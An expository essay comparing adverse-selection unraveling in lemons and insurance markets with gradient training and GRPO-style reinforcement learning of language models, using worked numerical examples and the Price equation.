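# Whether market unraveling through price and exit has a counterpart in gradient training

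## How does a lemons market unravel, and how does gradient training change a model?

In a lemons market, sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers pay for average quality, so owners of the better goods keep them, which lowers the average and then the price. Economists call this unraveling, and in the extreme case it ends all trade. Developers build nearly all current AI models with gradient training. A program measures how far a model's outputs fall short of a target, changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats this many thousands of times.

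In both a lemons market and gradient training, a series of small adjustments moves an average, sometimes to a result nobody wanted. The question for AI safety is whether a model in training can lose its good behaviour the way a market loses its good cars, with the better parts going first and each loss leading to the next. If it can, remedies from economics, such as warranties or compulsory membership, might work in training too. If not, any decline in training has other causes and needs other remedies. Answering the question requires an exact account of how the market unravels and a plain account of how training changes a model.

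### Akerlof's used cars

George Akerlof (1970) made the argument with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. "Lemon" is American slang for a car whose defects come to light after the sale. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded that year's economics prize to Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, judged the article probably the most important single contribution to the literature in its field.

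Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. Every car is therefore worth more to a buyer than to its owner, and if everyone could see quality, every car would be sold. But buyers cannot tell a car's quality before they pay, so even when they compete with each other, they will offer at most 1.5 times the average quality of the cars on sale.

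When all the cars are on sale, their average quality is 1 and buyers offer 1.5. Owners of cars with quality above 1.5 keep them. The remaining cars range from 0 to 1.5 and average 0.75, so buyers lower their offer to 1.125. Owners of cars between 1.125 and 1.5 then withdraw, which lowers the average to about 0.56 and the offer to 0.84. Each round cuts the offer by a quarter, and no offer above zero is stable.

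The same conclusion follows without any rounds. At any price p up to 2, the owners willing to sell are those with cars of quality p or less, so the average car on sale has quality p/2. Buyers value that car at 0.75p, which is less than p, so nobody buys. Siegelman (2024) points out in *Risky Business*, a review essay on insurance markets, that price normally balances the quantities people offer and want, as in a textbook market, but here it also determines which goods are offered. A lower price reduces the average quality of the cars on sale, and if quality falls faster than price, cutting the price attracts no buyers.

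Three journals rejected Akerlof's paper before a fourth took it. Reviewers at one of them objected that, if he were right, no goods could be traded. But trade stops entirely only in the extreme case. If quality runs from 1 to 2 instead, and buyers value a car at 1.2 times its quality, the opening offer is 1.8. Owners of the best fifth of the cars withdraw them, and the offer falls to 1.68, then to about 1.61. This time the falls get smaller and the offer settles at 1.5. At that price, the cars with quality between 1 and 1.5 are on sale. Their average quality is 1.25, which buyers value at 1.5, so buyers have no reason to offer less and none of the remaining owners has a reason to leave.

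| Offer | Quality 0 to 2, buyers at 1.5 times: price | Share of cars still on sale | Quality 1 to 2, buyers at 1.2 times: price | Share of cars still on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1.50 | 75% | 1.80 | 80% |
| Second | 1.13 | 56% | 1.68 | 68% |
| Third | 0.84 | 42% | 1.61 | 61% |
| Fourth | 0.63 | 32% | 1.56 | 56% |
| Limit | 0 | 0% | 1.50 | 50% |

In the second market, the unraveling stops partway but still does damage. Half the cars stay with owners who value them less than a buyer would, and because these are the better half, the market loses about 58 percent of the gains that open information would have allowed.

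Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on the quality of the worst car and the size of the buyers' premium. If the worst car has quality a and buyers value cars at m times their quality, with m between 1 and 2, the offer falls toward ma/(2 − m), as long as that is below the quality of the best car. If it is above, no sellers leave. The offer falls toward zero when a is zero, but some trade always survives when a is higher, because a buyer will pay more than a for even the worst car. *Topic 8*, a set of lecture slides on insurance (Hendren, 2023), gives the corresponding result that an insurance market unravels completely only if there are customers whose risk of loss comes arbitrarily close to certainty, although transaction costs can relax this requirement.

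### Five conditions

The argument rests on five conditions, and it helps to see what happens to the first car market when each one fails.

- Hidden quality. The buyer cannot tell good from bad at the time of paying. A reliable inspection would give each car its own price, and all of them would sell.
- A pooled price. Goods of differing quality fetch one price. A seller who can offer a credible warranty escapes the pool even though the buyer still cannot see under the bonnet.
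- An outside option that rises with quality. What an owner gets by staying out is worth more when the car is better. If every owner valued keeping a car at 0.5, whatever its quality, an offer of 1.5 would keep them all, and an offer of 0.4 would lose good and bad alike.
- Free exit. Owners can decline to sell. If the law compelled them, the average would stay at 1 and the price at 1.5, with the owners of the best cars bearing the loss.
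- A price that follows the average of those who remain. If a public body held the price at 1.5 and covered the buyers' losses, the cars above 1.5 would leave and nothing further would happen.

The last condition makes one departure lead to more. The other four explain why anyone leaves and why the better goods leave. Most real remedies work by removing one of the five conditions. Guarantees, for example, address the pooled price, and compulsory insurance restricts free exit. Siegelman reads Akerlof's article as being as much about such "counteracting institutions" as about collapse.

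A few participants of the very worst type can shut down a market more easily when people have outside options. Chang and Darst (2023), in *Moldy Lemons and Market Shutdowns*, study what happens when such participants enter a market where people can trade with several partners at once. Without outside options, the best type may stop trading and the price may rise for the others, but their incentive to trade a further unit is at least as strong as before, and the market closes only if the newcomers are numerous. With outside options, or a fixed cost of taking part, a small number of newcomers can be enough to close it. The best type leaves, which worsens the terms for everyone else, so the next best type now does better outside and leaves too, and so on down. Chang and Darst call this an exit cascade. They also find that it becomes more likely as people know their own types more precisely,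 because participants who know only that they belong to a broad group stay or leave together, and it takes a larger shock to move them.

### Equilibrium, and how traders reach it

Akerlof's model does not include time. It describes equilibrium, where supply equals demand at the going price and average quality, and the only equilibrium in the first car market has no trade. The sequence 1.5, 1.125, 0.84 shows one way a market might get there, assuming buyers base their offer on the last round's cars and owners react to the current offer. Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, make the same point about premiums. The market jumps straight to its new equilibrium if insurers know how customers will respond and customers can switch plans at no cost, but it gets there in steps if insurers set each year's premium from the previous year's enrolment.

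Traders could also reason their way to the end without making an offer. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) illustrates this with cars of three equally common grades. Buyers value the grades at $1,000, $500 and $0, while owners value them at $800, $400 and $0. No sensible buyer pays more than the average of $500. Owners of the best cars see this and stay away, so no sensible buyer pays more than $250, and owners of the middle grade stay away too. Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of dominated actions. Each round removes every action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do, and the next round applies the same test to the actions that remain.

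Wu and colleagues studied how long unraveling takes when traders can't reason it out and must learn from experience. They simulated a market with one buyer, who picks a price, and either 50 or 200 sellers, who each decide whether to list a car. Listing carries a small cost, sellers perceive the quality of their own cars with some error, and each trader sees only a noisy payoff for the action just taken (known as bandit feedback). In equilibrium, the buyer offers no more than the worst car is worth and nobody lists. Reaching that equilibrium by elimination takes at least 99 steps with 50 sellers and 399 with 200.

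Standard learning algorithms approached the collapse slowly, while an algorithm that Wu and colleagues designed to discount old experience got there much faster. Their explanation is that a choice that has done well for a long time builds up a high score. When other traders' behaviour turns it into a bad choice, the algorithm needs extra rounds to bring the score down, in proportion to all the time already elapsed, so each elimination takes longer than the one before. For a different game, built to have a long chain of eliminations, they prove that a broad family of standard algorithms can need exponentially many rounds. With 20 actions per player and steep enough penalties in that game, there is at least a one-in-four chance that one of the two players still gives the equilibrium action no probability after some 387 million rounds. They do not prove that bound for the lemons market, where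 their evidence is the simulation, with five runs per curve.

The simulated market also differs from Akerlof's in having a single buyer who sets the price, which affects the collapse itself because she gains by offering less than the cars are worth to her. With 50 sellers, quality runs from 26 to 75 and averages 50.5. The buyer values a car at 1.5 times its quality, so buyers bidding against each other would go up to about 75, enough to cover even the best car. The listing cost would then keep out only the sellers of the best nine or ten cars. The study does establish that knowing a market's equilibrium has no trade is not enough to predict how fast the market will reach it, since traders who learn by trial and error can take a very long time to get there.

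### A death spiral at Harvard

Evidence on used cars is mixed, and the records for health insurance are better. In insurance the roles are reversed, because the hidden quality is the customer's health. Insurers want healthy customers, and the premium rises as those customers leave. Insurers call the result a death spiral.

Cutler and Reber documented an unravelling in the health insurance that Harvard University offered its employees. Employees could choose a generous preferred provider organisation (PPO), which gave members a wide choice of doctors, or one of several cheaper, more restrictive health maintenance organisations (HMOs). For years Harvard covered much of the PPO's extra cost, and about 20 percent of enrolled staff chose it. In 1995 Harvard began paying the same fixed sum towards every plan, and employees paid the rest.

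The extra cost of the PPO for a family rose from about $500 in 1994 to about $1,000 in 1995. Some members left, and they were on average four years younger than those who stayed. The plan lost money on its remaining members, and the insurer, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, raised the 1996 premium by about 16 percent after inflation, which brought the extra cost to more than $2,000. Enrolment dropped to 8 percent, the plan lost money again, and Harvard and the insurer agreed to close it before the 1997 season.

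Unions representing about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 full-time staff did not accept the new rule until 1996, which gave Cutler and Reber a comparison group. In 1995 the PPO's share of family policies fell from 25 to 21 percent among staff under the new rule and stayed at 11 percent among the rest. The second rise in cost came almost entirely from the PPO, whose family premium rose by about $1,000 while the average HMO premium fell by about $100. Members who left the PPO at the end of 1995 had averaged $1,893 in medical spending that year, compared with $2,648 for those who stayed. So the price followed the average spending of the remaining members, as the fifth condition requires.

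The case also shows that known differences in quality can have the same effect as hidden ones when the price ignores them. Harvard knew how old its employees were, and age predicts medical spending, but its contribution did not vary with age. Cutler and Reber remark that this made it "as if the information were asymmetric".

Harvard's new rule started the spiral, though, and the plan closed with 8 percent of staff still in it because the parties could see where the premium was going. The university did not regret the reform on financial grounds. Cutler and Reber estimated the loss from adverse selection at 2 to 4 percent of baseline insurance spending, while competition among the insurers cut Harvard's premiums by 5 to 8 percent, mostly by reducing insurers' profits.

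*Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) compares Harvard with the Group Insurance Commission, which covers state and local employees in Massachusetts and faced the same pressure without a collapse. The family premium for the commission's most generous plan was some $2,500 above those of the HMOs, but the state paid 85 to 90 percent of the premium for any plan, so employees paid only about $600 of the difference. Healthy members did leave, and 43 percent of those who moved from the generous plan to an HMO came from the lowest-spending quarter of its members. However, fewer than 2 percent moved in a year, and the plan's share of enrolment fell only from about 30 percent in the early 1990s to 27 percent in 1997. Cutler and Zeckhauser also credit the commission's tight management of the plan's costs. Still, the contrast fits the mechanism well, since the subsidy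 weakened the link between who was in the pool and what a member paid to stay there.

### Hidden type and hidden action

Insurers also worry about moral hazard, which looks much like adverse selection in the accounts. People with generous cover may see the doctor more often because somebody else is paying. This is a problem of hidden action, because the insurer cannot observe or control what customers do once they have the policy, whereas adverse selection is a problem of hidden type, in which customers differ before they sign anything.

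An insurer whose average cost per member rises from $2,000 to $2,400 could be looking at either. Perhaps the healthy members left and the others behaved exactly as before. Perhaps nobody left and everybody used more care. The remedies differ, since a larger charge per visit discourages overuse but may also drive out members, and compulsory membership stops people leaving while doing nothing about what they spend. Only the first story is unraveling. Akerlof's cars do not deteriorate when the price falls; the same cars sit in different places. (The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, separates a change in the mix from a change in the members exactly.)

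The Harvard spending figures help distinguish the two. The insurer compared the spending of people who left the plan at the end of 1995 with that of people who stayed, over a full year in which both groups were in the same plan on the same terms. Generous cover could not have caused the gap between them, since both groups had it.

### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

A current AI model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The parameters determine those probabilities, and training consists of changing the parameters.

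To change them in a useful direction, developers need a number that measures how badly the model is doing. This is the loss. In the first and longest phase of training, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next in some human-written text, and low when it gave that word a high probability. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A gradient step moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

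new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that developers choose. A toy model might have one parameter, which starts at 0, and a loss equal to the square of the parameter's distance from 3. The gradient at 0 is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so the next step moves it to 1.08. The steps shrink as the parameter approaches 3. Training a large model adjusts billions of parameters at once in the same way, but estimates each gradient from a small sample of the training text, so individual steps are noisy. This arithmetic does not cover where the text comes from or whether the people who supply it can withhold it.

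Predicting text well does not make a model answer questions helpfully, so developers train it further. They describe these later phases in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from rewards. A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible outputs. To score those outputs, developers often show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. For tasks such as programming, an automatic test can supply the score instead. Either score is a proxy, a measured stand-in for true quality. True quality here means what the designers want from the model, whether or not anyone measures it.

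Reinforcement learning then repeats a short cycle. The model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a gradient step raises the probability of outputs that scored well relative to the others. In the simplest version the policy keeps one adjustable number for each possible output, and a higher number means a higher probability. Each step changes an output's number by

learning rate × the output's probability × (its score − the policy's average score)

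Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question and gives each a probability of 0.5. The reward model scores the first answer 1 and the second 0, so the average score is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, one training step raises the first answer's logit by 0.25 and lowers the second's by 0.25. The probabilities become about 0.62 and 0.38, and the average score rises to about 0.62. The probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27 after a second step, and about 0.80 and 0.20 after a third.

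A real model uses the same parameters for all its answers instead of storing a separate number for each. A training step that makes one answer more likely therefore also shifts the probabilities of other answers, including answers to questions that did not come up in that round of training.

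## What in gradient training could play the part of a price, a seller or an exit?

A market unravels because one price covers goods of differing quality and the owners of the better goods can refuse it. A counterpart in training would need a number that acts as the price, something that receives it, and a way for the recipient to leave. Several numbers in training look like prices at first: the gradient of each parameter, the average reward of a batch of outputs, and the single reward given for everything in an answer.

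### The gradient as a shadow price

In economics, the shadow price of a resource is the amount by which one more unit of it would improve the final result. An hour of machine time in a factory has a shadow price even if nobody buys or sells machine hours. A gradient is the same kind of quantity, with the loss as the final result.

*Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, uses a supply chain to show how market prices resemble the gradients computed in training. One company makes ethylene from natural gas, another makes plastic from the ethylene, and a third makes Tupperware from the plastic. Suppose, with simpler numbers than the post uses, that one more unit of plastic yields two more boxes, one more unit of ethylene yields half a unit of plastic, and one more unit of gas yields 0.4 units of ethylene. If a box sells for 1, competition sets the price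 of plastic at 2, ethylene at 1 and gas at 0.4. The price of each material is the price of the product made from it, multiplied by how much of that product one more unit of the material yields. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network, does the same multiplication, starting at the loss and working back through the network. The post claims an exact match only for competitive markets in equilibrium. Outside equilibrium, it compares a market to an unusual variant of gradient descent.

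Another LessWrong post, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, makes the match more precise. In a simple chain of companies, the shadow prices equal the gradients on a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes from an input. If each company then adjusts its production method to raise its profit at those prices, the adjustments are identical to gradient steps on the network's parameters. So activations correspond to goods and parameters to production methods. This is why the prices don't vanish when training finishes. At an optimum, the gradients on the parameters are zero because no company can gain by changing its production method, but a useful intermediate good still has value.

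The mathematics is sound, but the market it describes lacks the single average price that causes unraveling. Backpropagation computes a separate gradient for every activation and parameter, much as plastic and ethylene have separate prices. A seller whose price reflects the value of her own good has no reason to withdraw it. A training program does average each parameter's gradient over a batch of examples. If raising a parameter would reduce the loss at a rate of 3 on one text and increase it at a rate of 1 on another, the program raises the parameter and the model gets slightly worse on the second text, but that text stays in the batch.

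Parameters also fit the role of seller poorly. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the weights of a network trained by backpropagation all belong to one optimisation problem, rather than each having its own. They liken such training to a command economy, where a single authority decides both what to produce and who gets the credit. A parameter has no better option outside the network, and the update rule changes it regardless.

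### The average reward of a group

The price in a lemons market follows an average, and so does a number that many developers use in reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers one prompt several times, typically between 4 and 16 according to Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score to get the answer's advantage. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a maths question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the two correct attempts are above it and the two wrong ones below. (In this version the program also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.)

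Five items of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3, illustrate how this differs from a market. If they are cars and buyers value a car at 1.2 times its quality, buyers offer 3.6, and the owners of cars 4 and 5 withdraw them. If they are answers in a GRPO group with scores equal to their quality, their advantages are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so training raises the probability of answers 4 and 5.

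The difference grows with each round. In the market, the three remaining items average 2, so the offer drops to 2.4 and item 3 leaves. The mean is then 1.5 and the offer 1.8, so item 2 leaves too, leaving only item 1 at a price of 1.2. In training, the better answers gain probability, which raises the mean, and an answer that used to match the mean now falls below it. Training therefore has its own cascade, in which poor answers lose probability and each loss raises the standard for the rest. This cascade moves in the direction developers want if the scores track true quality.

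The mean also has much less influence in GRPO than a price has in a market. In the rule for a simple policy, each output's number changes in proportion to its score minus the policy's average score. Subtracting the same amount from every score lowers the average by that amount too, so these differences stay the same. The choice of baseline, the amount subtracted, therefore doesn't affect the expected step as long as it doesn't depend on the answer being evaluated.

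A good baseline reduces noise. Suppose the program trains the model with two equally likely answers, which score 1 and 0, on one sampled answer at a time with a learning rate of 1. With no baseline, the better answer's number rises by 0.5 when that answer is sampled and doesn't change when the other is, so it rises by 0.25 on average. With a baseline of 0.5, the number rises by 0.25 in both cases.

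*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested GRPO with the group mean replaced by a constant. With scores of 0 and 1, a constant of 0 trains only on correct answers, making them more likely, and a constant of 1 trains only on wrong answers, making them less likely. Both versions solved about as many problems at the first attempt as standard GRPO. An earlier study found an advantage in training on wrong answers alone, so this result may not hold everywhere. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the mean works as a price, because fixing the price in Akerlof's market stops the unraveling after one round of departures.

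Two complications make the group mean matter more in practice. One arises when scores are graded and every answer in the group is poor. If four wrong answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1, the mean is −1.75 and the last answer has an advantage of 0.75, so training makes a wrong answer more likely. Garg and colleagues identify this problem and expect it to be common early in training and on difficult tasks. They prevent it by keeping the baseline from falling below the minimum score for a correct answer. They trained models to judge solutions to coding and maths problems, and those trained with this floor did better than GRPO models on the subject they had not trained on. Something similar happens in a lemons market, where a mediocre car looks good among poor ones. But the answer that gains is still the best in its group, and it loses its advantage once the model produces enough better ones.

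The other complication arises when an answer's reward depends on the rest of the group. Some developers want varied answers, so they pay a bonus for being different from the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that subtracting the group mean then changes what training maximises. In a group of K answers, the expected step favours answers according to

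own expected reward − (effect on the other answers' rewards) / (K − 1)

A step that increased the group's total reward would add an answer's whole effect on the other answers' rewards to that answer's own reward. GRPO subtracts part of that effect, so it favours an answer for lowering the others' rewards.

With groups of two, a diversity bonus has no effect. Suppose two answers of quality 0.8 each earn 2.4 if they differ and 0.8 if they are identical. Either way, both rewards equal their mean, so both advantages are zero and training does not favor different answers. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion surveys. With two samples per question, GRPO converged on the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method reduced it to 0.08.

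In this setting, one answer's presence changes what the others receive, as one seller's presence changes the price for the rest. But the minority answers disappear because they lose a comparison with the majority answer, while owners of good cars keep them off the market because they do better that way. Gao and colleagues could therefore bring the minority answers back by changing how the program calculates the advantage, without needing an incentive.

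### One reward for every step

Pooling does occur within a single answer. A model may write many lines of reasoning before it reaches a result, and the reward often comes only at the end. In the form of GRPO described in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), every word or word fragment in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose a correct solution has nine sound steps and one mistake that doesn't affect the result. If the solution's advantage is 0.5, all ten steps get 0.5. The training program has no information about which step was wrong, so the quality of each step is hidden and the shared advantage acts as a pooled price.

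In training, a step appears because the model gave it some probability, and no one can withdraw it for a better offer, as the seller of a good car can. Without such exits, scoring sound and unsound steps together mainly adds noise, which repetition reduces. Suppose that at a certain point in a solution the model writes step A half the time and step B half the time. Solutions with A are correct in 70 percent of cases, and solutions with B in 40 percent. The mean score is 0.55, so over many attempts A has an average advantage of 0.15 and B an average of −0.15. The update rule applies each advantage to the step that was in the answer, so A becomes more likely. A used-car buyer who could recognise a type of car from earlier sales in this way would no longer face hidden quality. The averaging fails when steps always occur together, so a useless habit that accompanies every piece of sound reasoning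 will keep sharing its reward.

Shared rewards do more damage when components can choose to take part. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes this problem in classifier systems, a type of learning program that John Holland developed in the 1980s, in which many small rules compete to act. The rules active when a reward arrives usually share it, so a rule can gain by being active at the right moment even if its action makes the system perform worse. Baum and Durdanovic call this a tragedy of the commons, the overuse of a resource that nobody owns. It is also close to adverse selection, because shared rewards attract rules that would earn nothing if the system could judge them separately. The steps of a language model's answer share their reward similarly, but they do not bid for a place in the answer.

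### Selection and transformation

An insurer's average cost can rise through selection, when healthy members leave, or through transformation, when members use more care. The biologist Richard Lewontin and the philosopher Elliott Sober used this distinction to clarify what natural selection explains.

Unraveling is a selection process. Whether gradient training is one too depends on what counts as the population. Standard gradient training keeps a single list of parameters and changes it slightly at each step, so there are no rival lists to displace. Some other training methods keep many parameter lists and discard the weaker ones.

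However, a reinforcement learning step also selects among outputs, because it moves the policy's probability from some outputs to others. Each output's wording and quality stay the same, while its share of what the model produces rises or falls.

### The Price equation on five items

The geneticist George Price found an identity that separates the two kinds of change exactly. Let q be the quality of an item and w its relative growth, which is its new share of the population divided by its old share. The average of w, weighted by the old shares, is always 1. The Price equation is

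change in mean q = Cov(w, q) + E(w × change in q)

The covariance, Cov(w, q), is positive if better items gain share and negative if they lose it. The other term, E(w × change in q), is the average change in the items themselves, weighted by each item's new share.

In the five-item market, each item starts with a share of one fifth. After items 4 and 5 leave, items 1, 2 and 3 have a third each. Relative growth, w, is therefore 5/3 for the items that stay and 0 for those that leave. The average of wq is 2, and the average of w times the average of q is 1 × 3 = 3, so the covariance is 2 − 3 = −1. Since no item's q changed, the mean of q falls by exactly 1, from 3 to 2.

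For training, suppose instead that each item grows by a factor of 1 + 0.1(q − mean). The factors are 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the covariance is 0.2, and the mean rises to 3.2. In the next round, the middle item's growth factor falls to 0.98 because the item is now below the mean. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 does nearly the same to a simple policy that gives five answers a probability of 0.2 each, raising the mean score to 3.199.

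In the table's third case, nobody leaves and every item loses one point of quality. Insurers call this pattern moral hazard.

| What happens to the five items | Cov(w, q) | E(w × change in q) | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners withdraw items 4 and 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| All five stay and each loses one point | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Each grows by 1 + 0.1(q − mean) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The equation separates a decline caused by members leaving from one caused by members changing, which look identical in the average. Anyone who claims that training has unraveled should be able to name a population in which the covariance is negative. If no such population exists, the members themselves have changed, and economic remedies for departures do not apply.

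The result depends on the choice of population, though. When the population is the five answers, the training step that raised the mean score from 3 to 3.2 is pure selection. If the population is instead the model itself, a single member whose quality is its average score, w cannot vary, so the covariance is 0 and the entire 0.2 appears in the other term. Both calculations correctly describe the same step.

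The equation also doesn't identify a cause. If a thief had stolen items 4 and 5, their relative growth would still be 0 and the covariance would still be −1. A higher price would bring back cars that their owners had withdrawn, but not stolen ones.

### Frank's general law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has used the Price equation to make a much broader claim. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that natural selection, gradient descent, Bayesian updating and most other learning algorithms follow one formula:

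change in parameters = M × f + b + noise

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric M is a matrix that rescales the force in each direction. The bias b covers other systematic influences, such as momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one. In ordinary gradient descent, f is the gradient and M is a constant.

The formula comes from the covariance term. Frank fits a straight line to relative growth as a function of the trait, so the covariance equals the slope of that line times the variance of the trait. For the five answers in training, each extra point of quality adds 0.1 to the growth factor and the variance is 2, so the covariance is 0.2. To get from a population to a single list of parameters, he shrinks the variance among members towards zero, and the fitted slope becomes an ordinary gradient. The spread of the population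 can then no longer supply the metric M. In biology, the variation in a population sets this metric, but in machine learning the designer chooses or calculates it.

Frank's result shows that evolutionary biologists and machine-learning researchers have been using closely related mathematics, so results from one field can suggest methods in the other. He says that the law is not an empirical hypothesis and calls it "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". The Price equation defines relative growth from the shares before and after a change, so it holds for any change.

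The formula also holds for the used cars. The line that best fits their relative growth has a slope of −0.5, and multiplying that by the variance of 2 gives the covariance of −1. The source of the slope is what matters for unraveling. In the market, the slope is negative because all sellers face the same price and the owners of better cars have more to gain by refusing it. In the training step, it is positive because the update rule multiplies each answer's advantage by a positive learning rate. The formula includes neither reason, so its fit to both processes is no evidence that they share a mechanism.

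### Learning systems with real prices

Some learning systems do have prices, trades and bankruptcies, because their designers put them there. The best known is the Hayek machine, which Eric Baum built and described in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999). He named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people. In a later version by Baum and Durdanovic, the agents are small computer programs that each hold some money and bid in a series of auctions for control of a problem. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner and takes its actions. It then collects any reward, along with the winning bid in the next auction. An agent can therefore earn money by leaving the problem in a state that others will pay for.

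Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, and the system removes an agent if its wealth falls below its starting capital. Starting from random programs, this economy learned to rearrange coloured blocks to match almost any target stack 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. The results depended on strict rules about ownership and money. When Baum and Durdanovic picked the winning bidder at random, with higher bids improving the odds, the system never got past 6 blocks. When a tax on computation drained money too quickly, the economy collapsed to essentially random agents.

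That collapse differs from unraveling because the Hayek machine removes agents that go bankrupt, whereas sellers in an unraveling market choose to leave. The trades do resemble those in Akerlof's market. An agent that has brought the problem to a promising state can keep control by outbidding the others, just as the owner of a good car can keep it. Unlike Akerlof's buyers, though, the agents can inspect what they are buying. Before bidding, each agent simulates its own program on the current state and estimates the value of the result, so a promising state can fetch a higher price than a poor one.

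Chang and colleagues combined such a market with gradient training. Their agents also bid for the right to act, but each uses a neural network to set its bids, and a gradient-based method trains that network to increase the agent's profit. The winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes it sensible to bid what the opportunity is worth. The set of agents is fixed and none goes bankrupt. Prices can therefore be combined with gradient training, but here the prices come from the auction, and the agents have separate interests because the designers gave each one its own objective.

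Chang and colleagues also show that a worse participant can shut out a better one even when no quality is hidden. Suppose one agent values the right to act at 1 and another at 2. If the weaker agent bids 100 and the stronger bids 0, the weaker agent wins and pays nothing. To win, the stronger agent would have to pay 100 for something it values at 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Chang and colleagues address this by giving every agent a duplicate, which competes with it and has the same valuation. In a simple test with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, agents with duplicates learned to bid closest to the true values.

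The more recent *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents that share the same underlying model but have different written prompts. Agents pay rent, and the system removes and replaces those whose wealth turns negative. On a set of maths problems, agents limited to short outputs started at 15.9 percent correct and reached 57.0 percent in the best run, compared with 51.9 percent for a single unrestricted agent. The average over runs was 43.9 percent, so the market did not reliably beat the single agent. The model's parameters stayed frozen, with no gradient steps, so all the improvement came from changes in the population of prompts.

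This system also comes close to having a pooled price. The designers set each agent's bid when it joins and never change it. Once an agent's condition for acting is met, it pays the previous agent the same amount for good work as for poor work. An agent that keeps buying poor work may go bankrupt. But agents that produce good work cannot hold it back for a better price, so overpaying for poor work does not drive good work off the market.

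## Does anything drop out while a model is being trained?

Outputs, features and parts of a network drop out of use during training, although nothing inside a training run can turn down a price. We can compare these losses with unraveling by asking what triggers each one, whether the best go first, and whether each loss worsens the terms for the rest. In a lemons market, sellers leave because they have a better alternative elsewhere, those with the best goods leave first, and every departure lowers the price.

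### Outputs that the model stops producing

Reinforcement learning scores only the answers a model samples. If the model samples eight answers at a time, an answer with a 1 percent probability goes unscored in about 92 percent of groups. Training on the other answers may still shift its probability, but the shift doesn't reflect how good the unscored answer is. If early samples made a good answer look bad, the model may then sample it too rarely to correct the mistake.

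Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this problem in people and organisations and called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one. Learners repeat what worked, so they keep collecting evidence about options they overrate and stop collecting it about options they underrate.

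A learner repeatedly chooses between a sure 3 points and a gamble that pays 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is better, averaging 3.2 points. The learner tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far, taking the gamble if they are tied. One time in five, the first gamble pays nothing, so its average is 0 and the learner never picks it again. A loss slightly later can have the same effect, since a 4 followed by a 0 averages only 2. About 49 percent of such learners have given up the gamble by its third draw, and three-quarters eventually do.

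Evidence that people behave this way is mixed. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, gave 42 students this choice 400 times without telling them the odds, and they picked the gamble 48 percent of the time. When the gamble paid 32 points one time in ten, which also averages 3.2, they picked it only 22 percent of the time. Earlier experiments with the same choices had found rates of 63 and 28 percent. The hot stove effect is hard to isolate because people also tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, which makes the first gamble more attractive and the second less so. Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk when payoffs changed over time.

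A program that follows a fixed rule has no such psychology, and its bias can be calculated. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if the learner keeps sampling a bad-looking option, but less often. In one example, payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws twice, then draws ten more times if those two averaged above zero but only once more if they averaged below. The final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59 percent of learners end up with a negative one. This happens because ten more draws shrink an initial average of 1 to about 0.17 in expectation, while one more draw shrinks an initial average of −1 only to −0.67. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias grows to −0.705.

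This version is closer to a language model, which rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. But the bias fades as samples accumulate, and it is not always downward. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves a downward bias for many standard learning algorithms, while *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping when results look good, or choosing the best-looking option at the end, pushes estimates up.

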